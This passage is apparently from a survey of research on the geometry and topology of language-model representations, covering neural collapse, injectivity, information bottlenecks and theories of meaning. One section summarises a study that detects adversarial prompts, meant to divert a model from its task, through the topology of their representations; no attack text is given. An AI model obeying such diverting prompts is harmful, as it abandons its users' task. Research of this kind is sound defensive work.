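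By contrast, in all six layers of a Pythia transformer with 70 million parameters, perforation dropped early in training and then stayed below about 2, or fewer than three loops per sentence. It also vanished in a larger Pythia model on random words, so in transformers it didn't distinguish language from nonsense. A convolutional network, in which each unit connects only to nearby tokens, had values of 3 to 6 in its middle layers. Fitz and colleagues suggest that transformer representations have few holes, and so fill something like a solid ball, because transformer layers are fully connected.

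A single sentence supplies few points for a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the lack of loops is weak evidence for a solid ball. Besides their connections, the models also differed in other ways, such as size and training data. The result is consistent with the circle of months, because that circle appears when researchers compare the vectors of all 12 months, and hardly any sentence mentions all 12.

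Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, used a different cloud, in which each point is the representation of a prompt's last token. They compared normal prompts with adversarial ones, which are meant to divert a model from its task, in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they drew 64 samples of 4,096 prompts of each kind and computed barcodes.

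| Measurement | Adversarial prompts compared with normal ones | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Average ε at which pieces merge | Higher in all six models | None |
| Number of loops | Lower in five models | No consistent direction in LLaMA-3 70B; higher in the last layer of Phi-3-mini |
| Average lifetime of a loop | Longer in all six models | Shorter in the last layer of Mixtral |

Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression", but two of the three measurements could change without any change in topology. Doubling the size of the square makes its pieces merge at 2 instead of 1 and its loop last for 0.83 instead of 0.41. The same would happen if the adversarial prompts were simply more spread out. Uniform scaling can't change the number of loops, so the loop count is the best evidence for a difference in shape, but it has no consistent direction in the largest model. In Mistral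 7B, the loops of normal prompts also had more equal lifetimes, which scaling wouldn't explain either.

A classifier given the barcode statistics told the two kinds of sample apart perfectly in every layer. Each barcode summarises thousands of prompts, which makes this result less impressive. Even a linear classifier given one prompt at a time was right 99.5% of the time in Mistral's first layer and 100% of the time in the later layers tested. Fay and colleagues value the barcodes more for describing the difference than for detecting it. They don't try to interpret the loops, so the result doesn't yet favour either the semantic or the resource description.

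### What next-token prediction requires a model to distinguish

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) derives exactly which differences an ideal predictor needs to preserve, whatever shape its vectors form. He supposes that a text depends on some hidden state of the world, such as which language its author speaks, and that the model assigns each state a code, which several states may share.

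Suppose half of all texts are about sailors and half about farmers. After "In the morning he went to the", the next word is "boat" 80% of the time for sailors and "barn" 20% of the time. For farmers the percentages are reversed. A model that distinguishes the two has an average loss of 0.50 here, because the next word is uncertain even when the state (sailor or farmer) is known. If a model gives both states the same code, the best it can do is assign each word a probability of 50%, which has a loss of 0.69. Merging the two states therefore raises the loss by 0.19.

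In general, the lowest loss that an encoding allows is

L = H(Y | C, W) + E_C [ Σₓ πₓ JSₓ ]

Y is the next token, C the context and W the state. The entropy H is the uncertainty about the next token that remains when both the context and the state are known. In the excess term, E_C averages over contexts, πₓ is the probability of code *x*, and JSₓ is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the next-token probabilities of the states that share that code. It measures the average extra loss from predicting with the states' pooled probabilities instead of each state's own. The divergence is zero only if those probabilities are identical, so the excess is zero only if the encoding separates states with different next-token probabilities.

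States with the same next-token probabilities in practically every training context form an *equivalence class*, and the set of these classes is a *quotient*. The simplest encoding without excess loss has exactly one code per class. Encodings that distinguish states within a class predict equally well, so only a preference for simplicity would favour merging equivalent states.

If something does force a model to economise, the cheapest distinctions should go first. If the difference between sailors and farmers mattered in only one context in a thousand, merging them would cost 0.0002 per token. The model would then do badly on later texts in which the difference mattered more. This fits the weak resource description. (Information bottleneck theory studies the same trade-off.)

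Dalla Riva checked the formula on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*, with languages as the states, and experimented with small transformers. The theorem describes the best achievable loss, not what training will produce. It also treats codes as labels with no distances between them, so any arrangement of the vectors for cat, dog, car and bus satisfies it, as long as all four differ.

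### From semantic clusters to equal spacing

According to the theory of *neural collapse*, when a network is trained to sort inputs into equally common classes until the loss is almost zero, all inputs in a class tend to end up with the same vector in the last layer. The vectors of different classes become equally far apart. With *K* classes, each pair has a cosine of −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and −0.14 for eight. Cars are then as far from trucks as from dogs, so the distances don't show which classes are alike.

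Next-token prediction resembles this kind of task when contexts are long, because most long contexts occur only once and so have a single correct continuation. If neural collapse applied, training on them should erase similarities of meaning. A short context such as "San Francisco is famous for its", however, occurs many times with different next words, and the next words it shares with other contexts can draw the contexts' vectors together.

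Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested this on three artificial languages in *Structure Before Collapse*. In the simplest one, each input is an identification number, a shade of colour and a variety of shape. For example, the correct output for "768, dark red, small circle" is the single token "red circle". Two colours and four shapes make eight outputs, and there are 800 inputs, each with its own number. Because each output is a separate token, nothing in the labels indicates that "red circle" is closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

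The researchers compared the Gram matrix of the last layer with two ideal tables. The semantic table shows how many attributes each pair of inputs shares, and the other shows only whether the pair has the same output. After about 30 passes through the data, the Gram matrix closely matched the semantic table, with correlations near 1 in some models. By 10,000 passes, the match had weakened and the outputs had moved toward equal spacing. The largest models had the clearest semantic geometry early on and came closest to equal spacing later. Eight equally spaced outputs need only seven dimensions, and these models had up to 64, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain why the semantic pattern appeared.

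The semantic geometry appears even though each input has only one correct output. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a much simpler model, which adds up a vector for each input token and rescales the sum to length 1. They proved, under some assumptions about the starting weights, that its first training step favours the semantic pattern. A complete input has one output, but "dark red" and "light red" each occur with all four red outputs. The first updates therefore push both vectors toward the same four output vectors. So the semantic geometry still comes from co-occurrence, but between outputs and parts of the input rather than whole contexts. The best solution for this model has equal spacing only because of the rescaling. Without rescaling, the model keeps the semantic geometry.

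The other two languages were more like real ones. In one, the subject and the verb each belong to one of ten categories and together determine the category of the object. In the other, the relevant word depends on the structure of a tree. Semantic geometry again appeared early and then faded, although less completely. In the tree language, models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of it than wider ones, just as the autoencoder's semantic arrangement of the months was weaker when it had more dimensions. The tree language has 16 outputs, and spacing 16 points equally takes 15 dimensions, so the narrowest models could not reach that end state.

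### Why a large model may stop short

We have several reasons to doubt that a large language model would reach equal spacing. Zhao and colleagues trained on the same few examples thousands of times, whereas a language model usually sees most of its text about once. Its loss also can't fall to zero on new text, because the next word is often uncertain. When the same context recurs with different continuations, theory predicts a final geometry based on co-occurrence instead of equal spacing. Such repetition is common in the first few tokens of each document, but we don't know how much those tokens influence the rest of training.

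The number of tokens is a weaker obstacle to equal spacing. Spacing 32,000 tokens exactly equally would take 31,999 dimensions, and LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096. But it has ample room to space them almost equally, since even random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Some tokens are also far more common than others, and in that case the theory predicts that similarity depends on frequency.

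The evidence from real models is mixed. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) examined hundreds of language models and found that the properties of neural collapse emerge as models become larger and train longer. Models with more of these properties tended to generalise better, even among models of the same size. But graded similarities survive in finished models. Nava and Wyart found that birds are nearer to fish than to flowers in Gemma's output vectors, which equal spacing would rule out. The angles that Kozlowski and Boutyline compared with human ratings are less relevant here because they come from middle layers, where Zhao and colleagues also found that semantic structure can persist. Large models may therefore move toward equal spacing without reaching it. A more direct test would be to measure the last layer of one large model throughout an unusually long training run.

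### Different prompts have different vectors

Neural collapse in its ideal form merges all inputs that have the same output, but a real transformer apparently keeps every input distinct. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that the function from a prompt to its last token's representation is almost certainly *injective*, meaning that different prompts always have different representations.

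This is surprising because parts of a transformer discard information. Normalisation, for instance, can turn (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) into the same vector. But prompts are a finite set of points in a continuous space, so the model almost never maps two of them to exactly the same point. Similarly, folding a sheet of paper with a few tiny dots on it brings many blank places together, but one dot will almost never land exactly on another.

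The proof fixes two prompts and varies the model's parameters. Suppose a toy model has one parameter θ and represents the prompts by the numbers θ and θ². These are equal only if θ is 0 or 1, and a θ drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either. The same reasoning works for a transformer made of *analytic* functions, which equal a power series around every point. The squared distance between the two prompts' vectors is then an analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane.

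The last step is to find one setting of the weights at which the two vectors differ. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off everything except the embeddings is enough. If they end in the same token, an attention head can be made to attend to the first position where they differ. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, so their exceptional sets together still have no volume, and random starting weights avoid them with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that no finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps can move the weights into these sets, because a step almost never flattens a region with volume into one without.

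One can still build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also doesn't cover quantisation, which rounds numbers to a few digits. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in any of the models they tested. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, compared over 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none.

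They also recovered prompts from hidden states. Their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed vector, then does the same for the second, and so on. In GPT-2 Small it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in an average of 28 seconds. It needs the vector at every position. The last vector alone identifies the prompt in principle, but the paper gives no efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

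"Invertible" also has a narrow meaning here, which does not imply that very close vectors come from similar inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that an input constructed to produce nearly the same output as a given text need not resemble that text.

### Margins and precision

The theorem holds for untrained transformers as well as trained ones, so training can't be what keeps inputs distinct. Having few dimensions doesn't prevent inputs from staying distinct either, since even the toy model with one number per prompt is injective for almost every θ. But later layers can respond to the difference between two vectors only if the vectors are far enough apart, given rounding and interference. Similarly, Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm is guaranteed to work only if any noise is smaller than half the distance between the closest candidates.

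At finite precision, some collisions are unavoidable. A vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits per entry it has 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. Nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish, so a sample of real text is unlikely to reveal any collisions.

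Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) show in *Transformers need glasses!* that a model can lose the distinction between two sequences even when neither is gibberish. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token in a series of ones and a single zero. With 99 ones, the average is 0.99. A common 16-bit format can represent only multiples of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1, so with more than 511 ones the average rounds to exactly 1, as if the zero weren't there. Barbero and colleagues also prove that, in transformers where information about position fades with distance, repeating the last token of a sequence changes the final representation less and less as the sequence grows. The vectors remain different in exact arithmetic, but a computer will eventually round them to the same values.

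They also gave Gemini 1.5 sequences of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last element. At around 300 elements, it began to answer "one". This resembles the theoretical result, but a hint that the answer might not be a one helped considerably, so at least part of the failure seems to come from how the model used the information rather than from losing it.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measures how close models come to collisions. One of his measures divides the distance between two representations by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. If changing five tokens moves the vector by 0.5, the ratio is 0.1. In LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, the ratios of the hardest pairs to separate became smaller as prompts grew longer. Rounding the representations to 8 bits caused no collisions in his samples, but rounding them to 4 bits caused a few,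 mostly in deeper layers.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even with 4-bit numbers, but they rounded the model's weights, which produces a slightly different model whose representations can still take finely graded values. Von Strauss restricted the representations themselves. Nikolaou and colleagues also found that the smallest distance between two prompts in Llama 3.1 8B grew from 0.001 in the first layer to 0.62 in the last. Von Strauss finds that the vectors get longer with depth and that the margins stay roughly constant once he corrects for this, so the larger distance may not mean that later layers separate prompts better.

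### Whether the structure is a topology

In the strict sense, the topology of a finite set of distinct points is trivial, because every point is a separate piece. If two models each map the same million prompts to distinct points, the two sets of points have the same topology, even if one model is fully trained and the other has random weights. Topology in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish a semantic arrangement from an arbitrary one.

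Topology becomes informative when the inputs vary continuously or a researcher chooses a scale at which to connect the points. For example, a researcher can ask whether a model's representation of the time of year closes into a loop between December and January. This is a topological question, but answering it from data requires choosing a measure of distance and deciding how large a gap counts as a break. A claim about holes in a latent space should therefore specify both choices and the set of inputs.

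The looser use of "topology" can be empty. *Semantic Topological Spaces* proposes that a network's output space is a quotient of its input space, formed by gluing together inputs that the network gives the same output. A commenter objects that this choice of topology makes the network continuous by definition, so topology contributes nothing. Dalla Riva's equivalence classes have more content, because they depend on which states lead to different text. But they form a partition, which can be defined without a topology. A transformer also doesn't turn each class into a single point. Two prompts with the same continuations still have different vectors, and the model can predict equally well as long as the difference doesn't affect its output.

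"Resource-constrained geometry" would be a more accurate name for the subject of the resource description, since limits on dimensions, precision and training act through angles and margins. The strong form of that description is also harder to defend under this name. Random weights already keep inputs distinct, so a stronger claim has to be that the model keeps them far enough apart to be useful. That requires specifying which pairs need a large margin, which for next-token prediction depends on how differently the two texts continue.

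## Compression, information and energy

The more differently two texts continue, the further apart a model needs to keep them, and information theory can measure that difference in bits. It also makes precise the claim that a model compresses its input. Researchers have used it to compare models' concepts with people's and to define distances in latent space. Two recent preprints connect meaning with the energy that computation uses, but the physical limit they rely on is far too loose to affect how a language model arranges its vectors.

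### Merging words that predict the same things

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Four equally likely words have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose the four words are followed only by "cushion" or "bank", with these probabilities:

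| Word | cushion | bank |
|---|---|---|
| sofa | 90% | 10% |
| couch | 80% | 20% |
| river | 10% | 90% |
| stream | 20% | 80% |

Without knowing the first word, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one. Knowing the first word reduces this to 0.595 bits on average, so the mutual information between the two words is 0.405 bits.

If a model gives "sofa" and "couch" the same code, Z, the code carries 1.5 bits about the first word instead of 2, and its information about the next word falls only from 0.405 to 0.397 bits. Merging "sofa" with "river" would also save half a bit, but the information about the next word would fall to 0.139 bits. The second merge loses about 37 times as much of this information because "sofa" and "river" have such different continuations.

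The *information bottleneck*, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000, turns this trade-off into an objective. The best code minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y),

where β sets how much a bit of prediction is worth. Merging "sofa" and "couch" lowers this quantity if β is below about 70, while merging "sofa" and "river" lowers it only if β is below about 1.9. With β at 10, the best code that gives each word a single symbol has one symbol for the furniture and one for the water.

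*Rate-distortion theory*, which goes back to Claude Shannon, has a similar objective:

I(X; X̂) + λ E[d(X, X̂)]

X̂ is the compressed version of X, and d measures the error from replacing X with X̂. Here, someone has to choose d. If d counted differing letters, a good code might merge "river" with "liver". In the information bottleneck, d follows from how the words predict what comes next.

In the furniture example, compression depends on distributional meaning, since one can save bits with little loss only by knowing which words people use alike. This is a simple case of the weak resource description. If two words had identical continuations, merging them would lose no information about what follows, as with the states in Dalla Riva's equivalence classes.

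A language model's training objective, however, contains only the prediction part, so it doesn't reward a small I(X; Z). Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost certainly have different vectors, so in exact arithmetic a vector identifies its prompt, and I(X; Z) equals H(X). In this sense the model doesn't compress at all. To find compression, researchers have to round the vectors, add noise or sort them into groups, and the result depends on how they do it.

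### Human categories and model clusters

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) sorts vectors into groups and compares the groups with human categories. The human data come from three psychology studies from the 1970s in which people rated how well items fit a category (a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin). Together the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The vectors for these items come from the input embeddings and hidden layers of more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

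They grouped the vectors with *k-means*, a method that divides points into a chosen number of clusters by reducing the distances between the points and the average of their cluster. They then measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best layer of a model typically scored about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and even word2vec did about as well as much larger models. For the input embeddings, the main text gives an average of about 0.45, but the appendix lists no language model with a score above 0.29, so it's unclear how well those embeddings match the human categories.

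Models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues computed the cosine between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared it with human typicality ratings. For the input embeddings of models that generate text, the correlations were mostly below 0.2, whereas word2vec reached 0.35 to 0.44. The layers that best separated the categories often matched the ratings no better than the input embeddings did, and in BERT they were clearly worse. The paper concludes that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but little of their internal structure.

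That conclusion depends on whether cosines measure typicality well. Word frequency and a shared average vector can both distort cosines. When Kozlowski and Boutyline instead measured positions along axes such as soft–hard, the highest correlation with human ratings was above 0.8. Shani and colleagues compared vectors rather than answers, so a model with a low correlation might still answer correctly that robins are more typical birds than penguins.

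Their main claim is that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. It rests on the following measure, for items X sorted into clusters C:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster)

The first term is the number of bits that the cluster reveals about the item, and the second is the distortion. A lower L means a better trade-off. We can calculate it for the earlier vectors cat (3, 1), dog (3, −1), car (−3, 1) and bus (−3, −1), with β = 1 as in the paper:

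| Clusters | Bits | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cat and dog; car and bus | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cat and car; dog and bus | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Each word separate | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Grouping the four words into animals and vehicles gives the same L as keeping all four apart. If we halve the length of every vector, the distortions shrink to a quarter, and the animal–vehicle clusters have the lower L, 1.25 against 2. Since L adds bits to squared distances, the balance between these terms depends on the scale of the vectors.

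For every model, the k-means clusters had a lower L than the human categories. The method almost guarantees this result, because k-means searches for clusters with low distortion in the model's own vectors, while nobody fitted the human categories to those vectors. If some people grouped "cat" with "car" because both begin with "c", their grouping would use exactly as many bits as the animal–vehicle clusters and still have an L of 10. Shani and colleagues instead interpret the result as a difference in strategy, with models favouring statistical efficiency and people favouring rich, flexible concepts.

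The gap therefore shows that human categories aren't the tightest clusters in a model's latent space, not that people compress less. Measuring how compact human concepts are for humans would require distances based on human judgments of similarity. The measure also doesn't seem to track ability. Across 13 models, L had no significant correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20, p = 0.51).

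By contrast, *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) argues that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same principle that makes human categories efficient, although some leading models developed simpler category systems. Zaslavsky and colleagues had earlier used the information bottleneck to study colour naming across languages, and described human colour naming as efficient compression. Whether human concepts count as efficient therefore depends on how one defines distortion.

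One part of the study follows a single model, OLMo-7B, through training and does not compare its efficiency with people's. The model's agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly. During this slower period, the layer with the best agreement shifted from 29 to 23. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that semantic geometry can fade from the last layer but persist in the middle ones.

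### Distance as a change in prediction

Mabrok uses information theory to measure distance instead of forming clusters. His *Fisher metric* gives a small step δ in latent space the squared length

δᵀ Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W δ,

where W is the unembedding table and p lists the next-token probabilities. This is the variance of the changes that the step makes to the tokens' scores, with each token weighted by its probability. Half of it is approximately the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the old and new probabilities, which is the extra loss from predicting with the new ones when the old ones are correct.

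Suppose "boat" and "barn" are the only possible next words and are equally likely. A step that raises the score of "boat" by 0.1 has a squared length of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.0025, so its length is 0.05. If "boat" already has a probability of 99%, the same step has a length of only 0.01, because it hardly changes the prediction. A step that raises both scores by 0.1 has a length of zero.

Unlike the cosine, this distance depends only on the model's predictions. But similarity of prediction can differ from similarity of meaning. The model could confidently predict "four" after both "Two plus two equals" and "The number of seasons in a year is", so they would be close together. "She drinks" and its French translation "Elle boit" would be far apart because different words follow them. Mabrok acknowledges that when the model is very confident, the metric nearly collapses, and representations can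 be close even if they differ in meaning.

The metric also covers only the next token. Two contexts might both continue with "the" and then diverge. The Fisher distance between them at the output is small, but a model may still need to keep them far apart in its middle layers, where later tokens can use the information.

### Tokens as regions

Mabrok also divides latent space into one region per token, consisting of the points where that token has the highest score. The *margin* of a point is the difference between its highest and second-highest scores. In the toy model from the opening section, "fish" had a score of 3 and "help" a score of 2, so the margin was 1. Near the boundary between two regions, the top two scores are almost equal, so the margin is small. The *expressibility gap* at a threshold ε is the share of the space where the margin is below ε.

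He proves that, for a smooth surface with well-behaved boundaries, this share grows in proportion to ε when ε is small. It works much like a map, where the area within a short distance of a border is about the length of the border times that distance. (His formula for the constant of proportionality is exact only if the margin grows equally fast everywhere along the boundaries, but the proportionality itself doesn't require this.)

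To test the prediction, he measured margins in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On a plot with logarithmic axes, proportional growth has a slope of 1, and the measured slopes ranged from 0.87 to 1.12. This agreement is weak evidence for a semantic surface, because almost any smooth spread of margins that doesn't thin out near zero will have the same slope, whatever shape the vectors form. The experiment also counted positions in text, while the theorem is about volume measured with the Fisher metric, which none of the experiments computed.

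A second theorem gives a minimum for the average squared distance between a point and the token that represents it. With N tokens on a surface of dimension k, the minimum is proportional to 1/N^(2/k). For k = 20, halving the minimum would take about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as many tokens. This limits how much a single token can convey. Mabrok interprets it more broadly, as a limit on how well discrete language can express continuous thought. But people and models rarely express something in a single token, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, each added token multiplies the number of possible messages by 50,000. The theorem therefore leaves open how well a sentence can express a thought.

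The word "semantic" adds an interpretation that this framework's proofs don't use. They would be just as valid if we called the surface a "predictive manifold", so the framework is semantic only in the distributional sense.

### How many directions vary at once

The framework assumes that representations lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the latent space. The surface's *intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it from a given point. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even when it lies in a space with thousands of dimensions.

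One of Mabrok's two methods compares each point's two nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is typically about twice as far away as the first. In 20 dimensions, it is only about 3.5% farther, because the number of points within a given distance grows very quickly. If μ is the ratio of the two distances, the estimate for *n* points is

k = n / Σ log μ.

In all six models, this estimate rose to a peak of 19 to 22 in the middle layers and then fell toward the output. A second estimator peaked at 23 to 30 and fell to between 11 and 17 in the last layer. Mabrok calls this profile an hourglass, although an hourglass is narrowest in the middle and the dimension is highest there. The last layers may remove variation that doesn't help predict the next token, which could explain the fall, but we can't tell from the dimension alone what they remove.

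The intrinsic dimension peaks at only 1–3% of the models' width, and Mabrok suggests this leaves room for substantial compression. But a small intrinsic dimension doesn't mean the other dimensions are unused. Haiku's curve of character counts has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but needs about six dimensions to keep the counts distinct. Similarly, if around 20 features vary at any one point and different features vary elsewhere, the representations could together use the whole space, as one would expect from superposition.

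The peak hardly changed between models with 768 and 2,048 dimensions. If width limited how many directions could vary at once, wider models should have higher peaks. This suggests that something else sets the peak, perhaps the text. But Mabrok had only about 1,800 vectors per layer, and estimates from so few points tend to be too low when the true dimension is high. Repeating the measurement with many more vectors would show whether the peak of 20 comes from the models or the method.

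The peak also seems to conflict with *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026), which describes three phases in which early layers mix information broadly between tokens, middle layers do compressed computation with little mixing, and late layers refine the result selectively. That would make the middle layers the most compressed rather than the least. Both could be right if they measure different things. If a few extremely long vectors put nearly all the variance in one direction, PCA would find almost a single dimension, but ordinary points could still differ from their neighbours in 20 dimensions. A claim that a layer "compresses" therefore needs to specify whether it concerns variance, neighbours or bits.

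### The energy cost of a bit

Computation also has a physical minimum cost. According to *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

k_B T ln 2

of energy as heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Real hardware uses far more energy than Landauer's minimum. An Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, consumes about 400 watts and can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so each operation uses at least 1.3 × 10⁻¹² joules. That is about 450 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Even if each operation erased 32 bits, the factor would still be about 14 million. Newer chips are more efficient, but a tenfold improvement would still leave a factor of more than a million.

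Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues that this minimum explains why meaning has the structure it does. A system with limited power can erase only so many bits per second. Li introduces a "Semantic Constant" B, which for a system with power P over a time Δt is about

B = PΔt / (k_B T ln 2).

Each step in the system's reasoning can have a complexity of at most B. Li concludes that a system that has to model a complicated world within this limit must use discrete symbols that it can combine and reuse, as in a language.

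The budget is much too large for that. With 400 watts at room temperature, B is about 1.4 × 10²³ bits for one second. The weights of a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters take up about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, so the limit would allow the chip to erase the entire model about a trillion times per second. A model could use an extremely wasteful code, with no symbols or reusable parts, and still stay far below the limit.

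The argument also treats two different quantities as one. Li measures the complexity of a step by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that describes it, while Landauer's principle concerns the number of bits erased. A very short program can set a billion memory cells to zero, which erases up to a billion bits. So a limit on energy doesn't translate into a limit on complexity, and Li postulates the connection instead of deriving it. As evidence, Li cites a well-known study of how a child learned words such as "water", and a decisive move by the Go program AlphaGo that human experts first dismissed as a mistake, but doesn't test the theory on a model.

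Part of Li's argument doesn't depend on energy. He proposes that two observations should count as having the same meaning if a limited agent can't distinguish their effects when it intervenes. He objects to defining meaning as closeness in latent space, since one can change the coordinates without changing what a system does. His definition is close to functional meaning and would be worth assessing without the thermodynamics.

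In *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, Gamal Eldin (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that energy use in current models is unrelated to the quality of their answers. He claims that a chip uses no more energy to produce a false token than a true one. This is plausible, because the chip performs the same kinds of operations in both cases, but the preprint doesn't measure energy.

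Gamal Eldin measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities. In the larger of his two experiments, GPT-4o-mini answered 1,000 mathematics problems at each of three levels of difficulty. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 82% to 62%, while its average entropy stayed almost the same, at 0.172, 0.167 and 0.186 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Three Llama models showed a similar pattern on 18 physics problems. He concludes that entropy does not indicate whether an answer is correct.

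The averages don't establish this. Suppose right answers always had an entropy of 0.15 nats and wrong ones 0.30. The average would rise from about 0.16 at the easiest level to 0.21 at the hardest, which would still count as flat under Gamal Eldin's threshold of 0.10. The actual differences were smaller, but the obvious test is still to compare right and wrong answers of the same difficulty. Averaging over every token in an answer could also hide high uncertainty at the one step where the model goes wrong.

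He also offers a theorem showing that the weights, the context and a sampling setting determine the entropy. Entropy can still easily be related to correctness, because the same weights and context also help determine whether the answer is correct.

### Which limits can shape the vectors

The important part of Gamal Eldin's argument for the resource description is that energy use can't directly influence where a model places its vectors if it doesn't enter the model's training. If someone trained a model twice with the same data, settings and starting weights, but the second time on a chip that used twice as much electricity, the two models would be identical unless the chips rounded numbers differently.

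Other limits do affect training. Width determines which tables of vectors are possible, and weight decay strengthened the clusters of related words in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder. The amount of data affects how many updates a token gets and which distinctions improve predictions.

When Shani and colleagues translated their items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models matched the human categories better than smaller ones did, while size made no clear difference in English. They suggest that the smaller models had seen too little text in the other languages. This is an interpretation, because they compared existing models and didn't vary the training data.

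Training at low numerical precision can round away small updates, so the model may never learn the distinctions that depend on them. Rounding the weights after training can blur distinctions the model has already learned, but it can't explain how the original geometry arose.

Energy can still affect the geometry indirectly. Electricity and chips cost money, so the budget influences which width, amount of text and number format developers choose, and these choices affect the geometry. But the same budget could pay for a wide model with little training or a narrow one with a lot, and the two might arrange the same words quite differently. An explanation of the arrangement therefore has to refer to the width, the data and the training settings, since the amount of energy used doesn't determine them.

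## What would make the structure semantic

The geometry could be semantic even if width, data and training settings fully explained it. Heat and the expansion of mercury fully explain a thermometer's reading, and the reading is still about temperature. Whether a model's vectors are about anything depends on what meaning requires, and researchers disagree on that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 poll in which about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model could come to understand language, in a non-trivial sense, from text alone.

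### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument that patterns of use are not enough for meaning. It defines *form* as anything observable about language, including marks on a page and bytes in a file, and *meaning* as a relation between expressions and the *communicative intents* that people use them to convey. Formally, the relation is a set of pairs (e, i), such as the sentence "Open the window!" and the wish that somebody open a particular window, which is not itself part of the language. Text contains only the first member of each pair, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn the relation.

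In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can only reuse an old reply such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer, because it can't connect "stick" or "bear" with anything on the island. GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on it.

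That part of the argument is now less convincing. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) notes that language models already gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and it changes the story so that the islander never notices the substitution. The octopus still couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. But this limitation only shows that the octopus lacks the meaning of "coconut" if meaning requires a connection to the object.

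### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that it does. No aphid-sized accordion exists, but people understand the phrase immediately. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people who didn't know this could think of them as two different things. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to its referents. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, so nobody can have learned the concept by considering everything it covers. These stamps all play roughly the same role, in that people pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

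This view is called *conceptual role theory*, and it is a version of the functional meaning described in the opening section. On this view, reference is one optional part of a word's role. The octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, much as people lacked part of the role of "water" before they knew it was H₂O. Piantadosi and Hill infer that determining whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, and that knowing its training data and objective is not enough.

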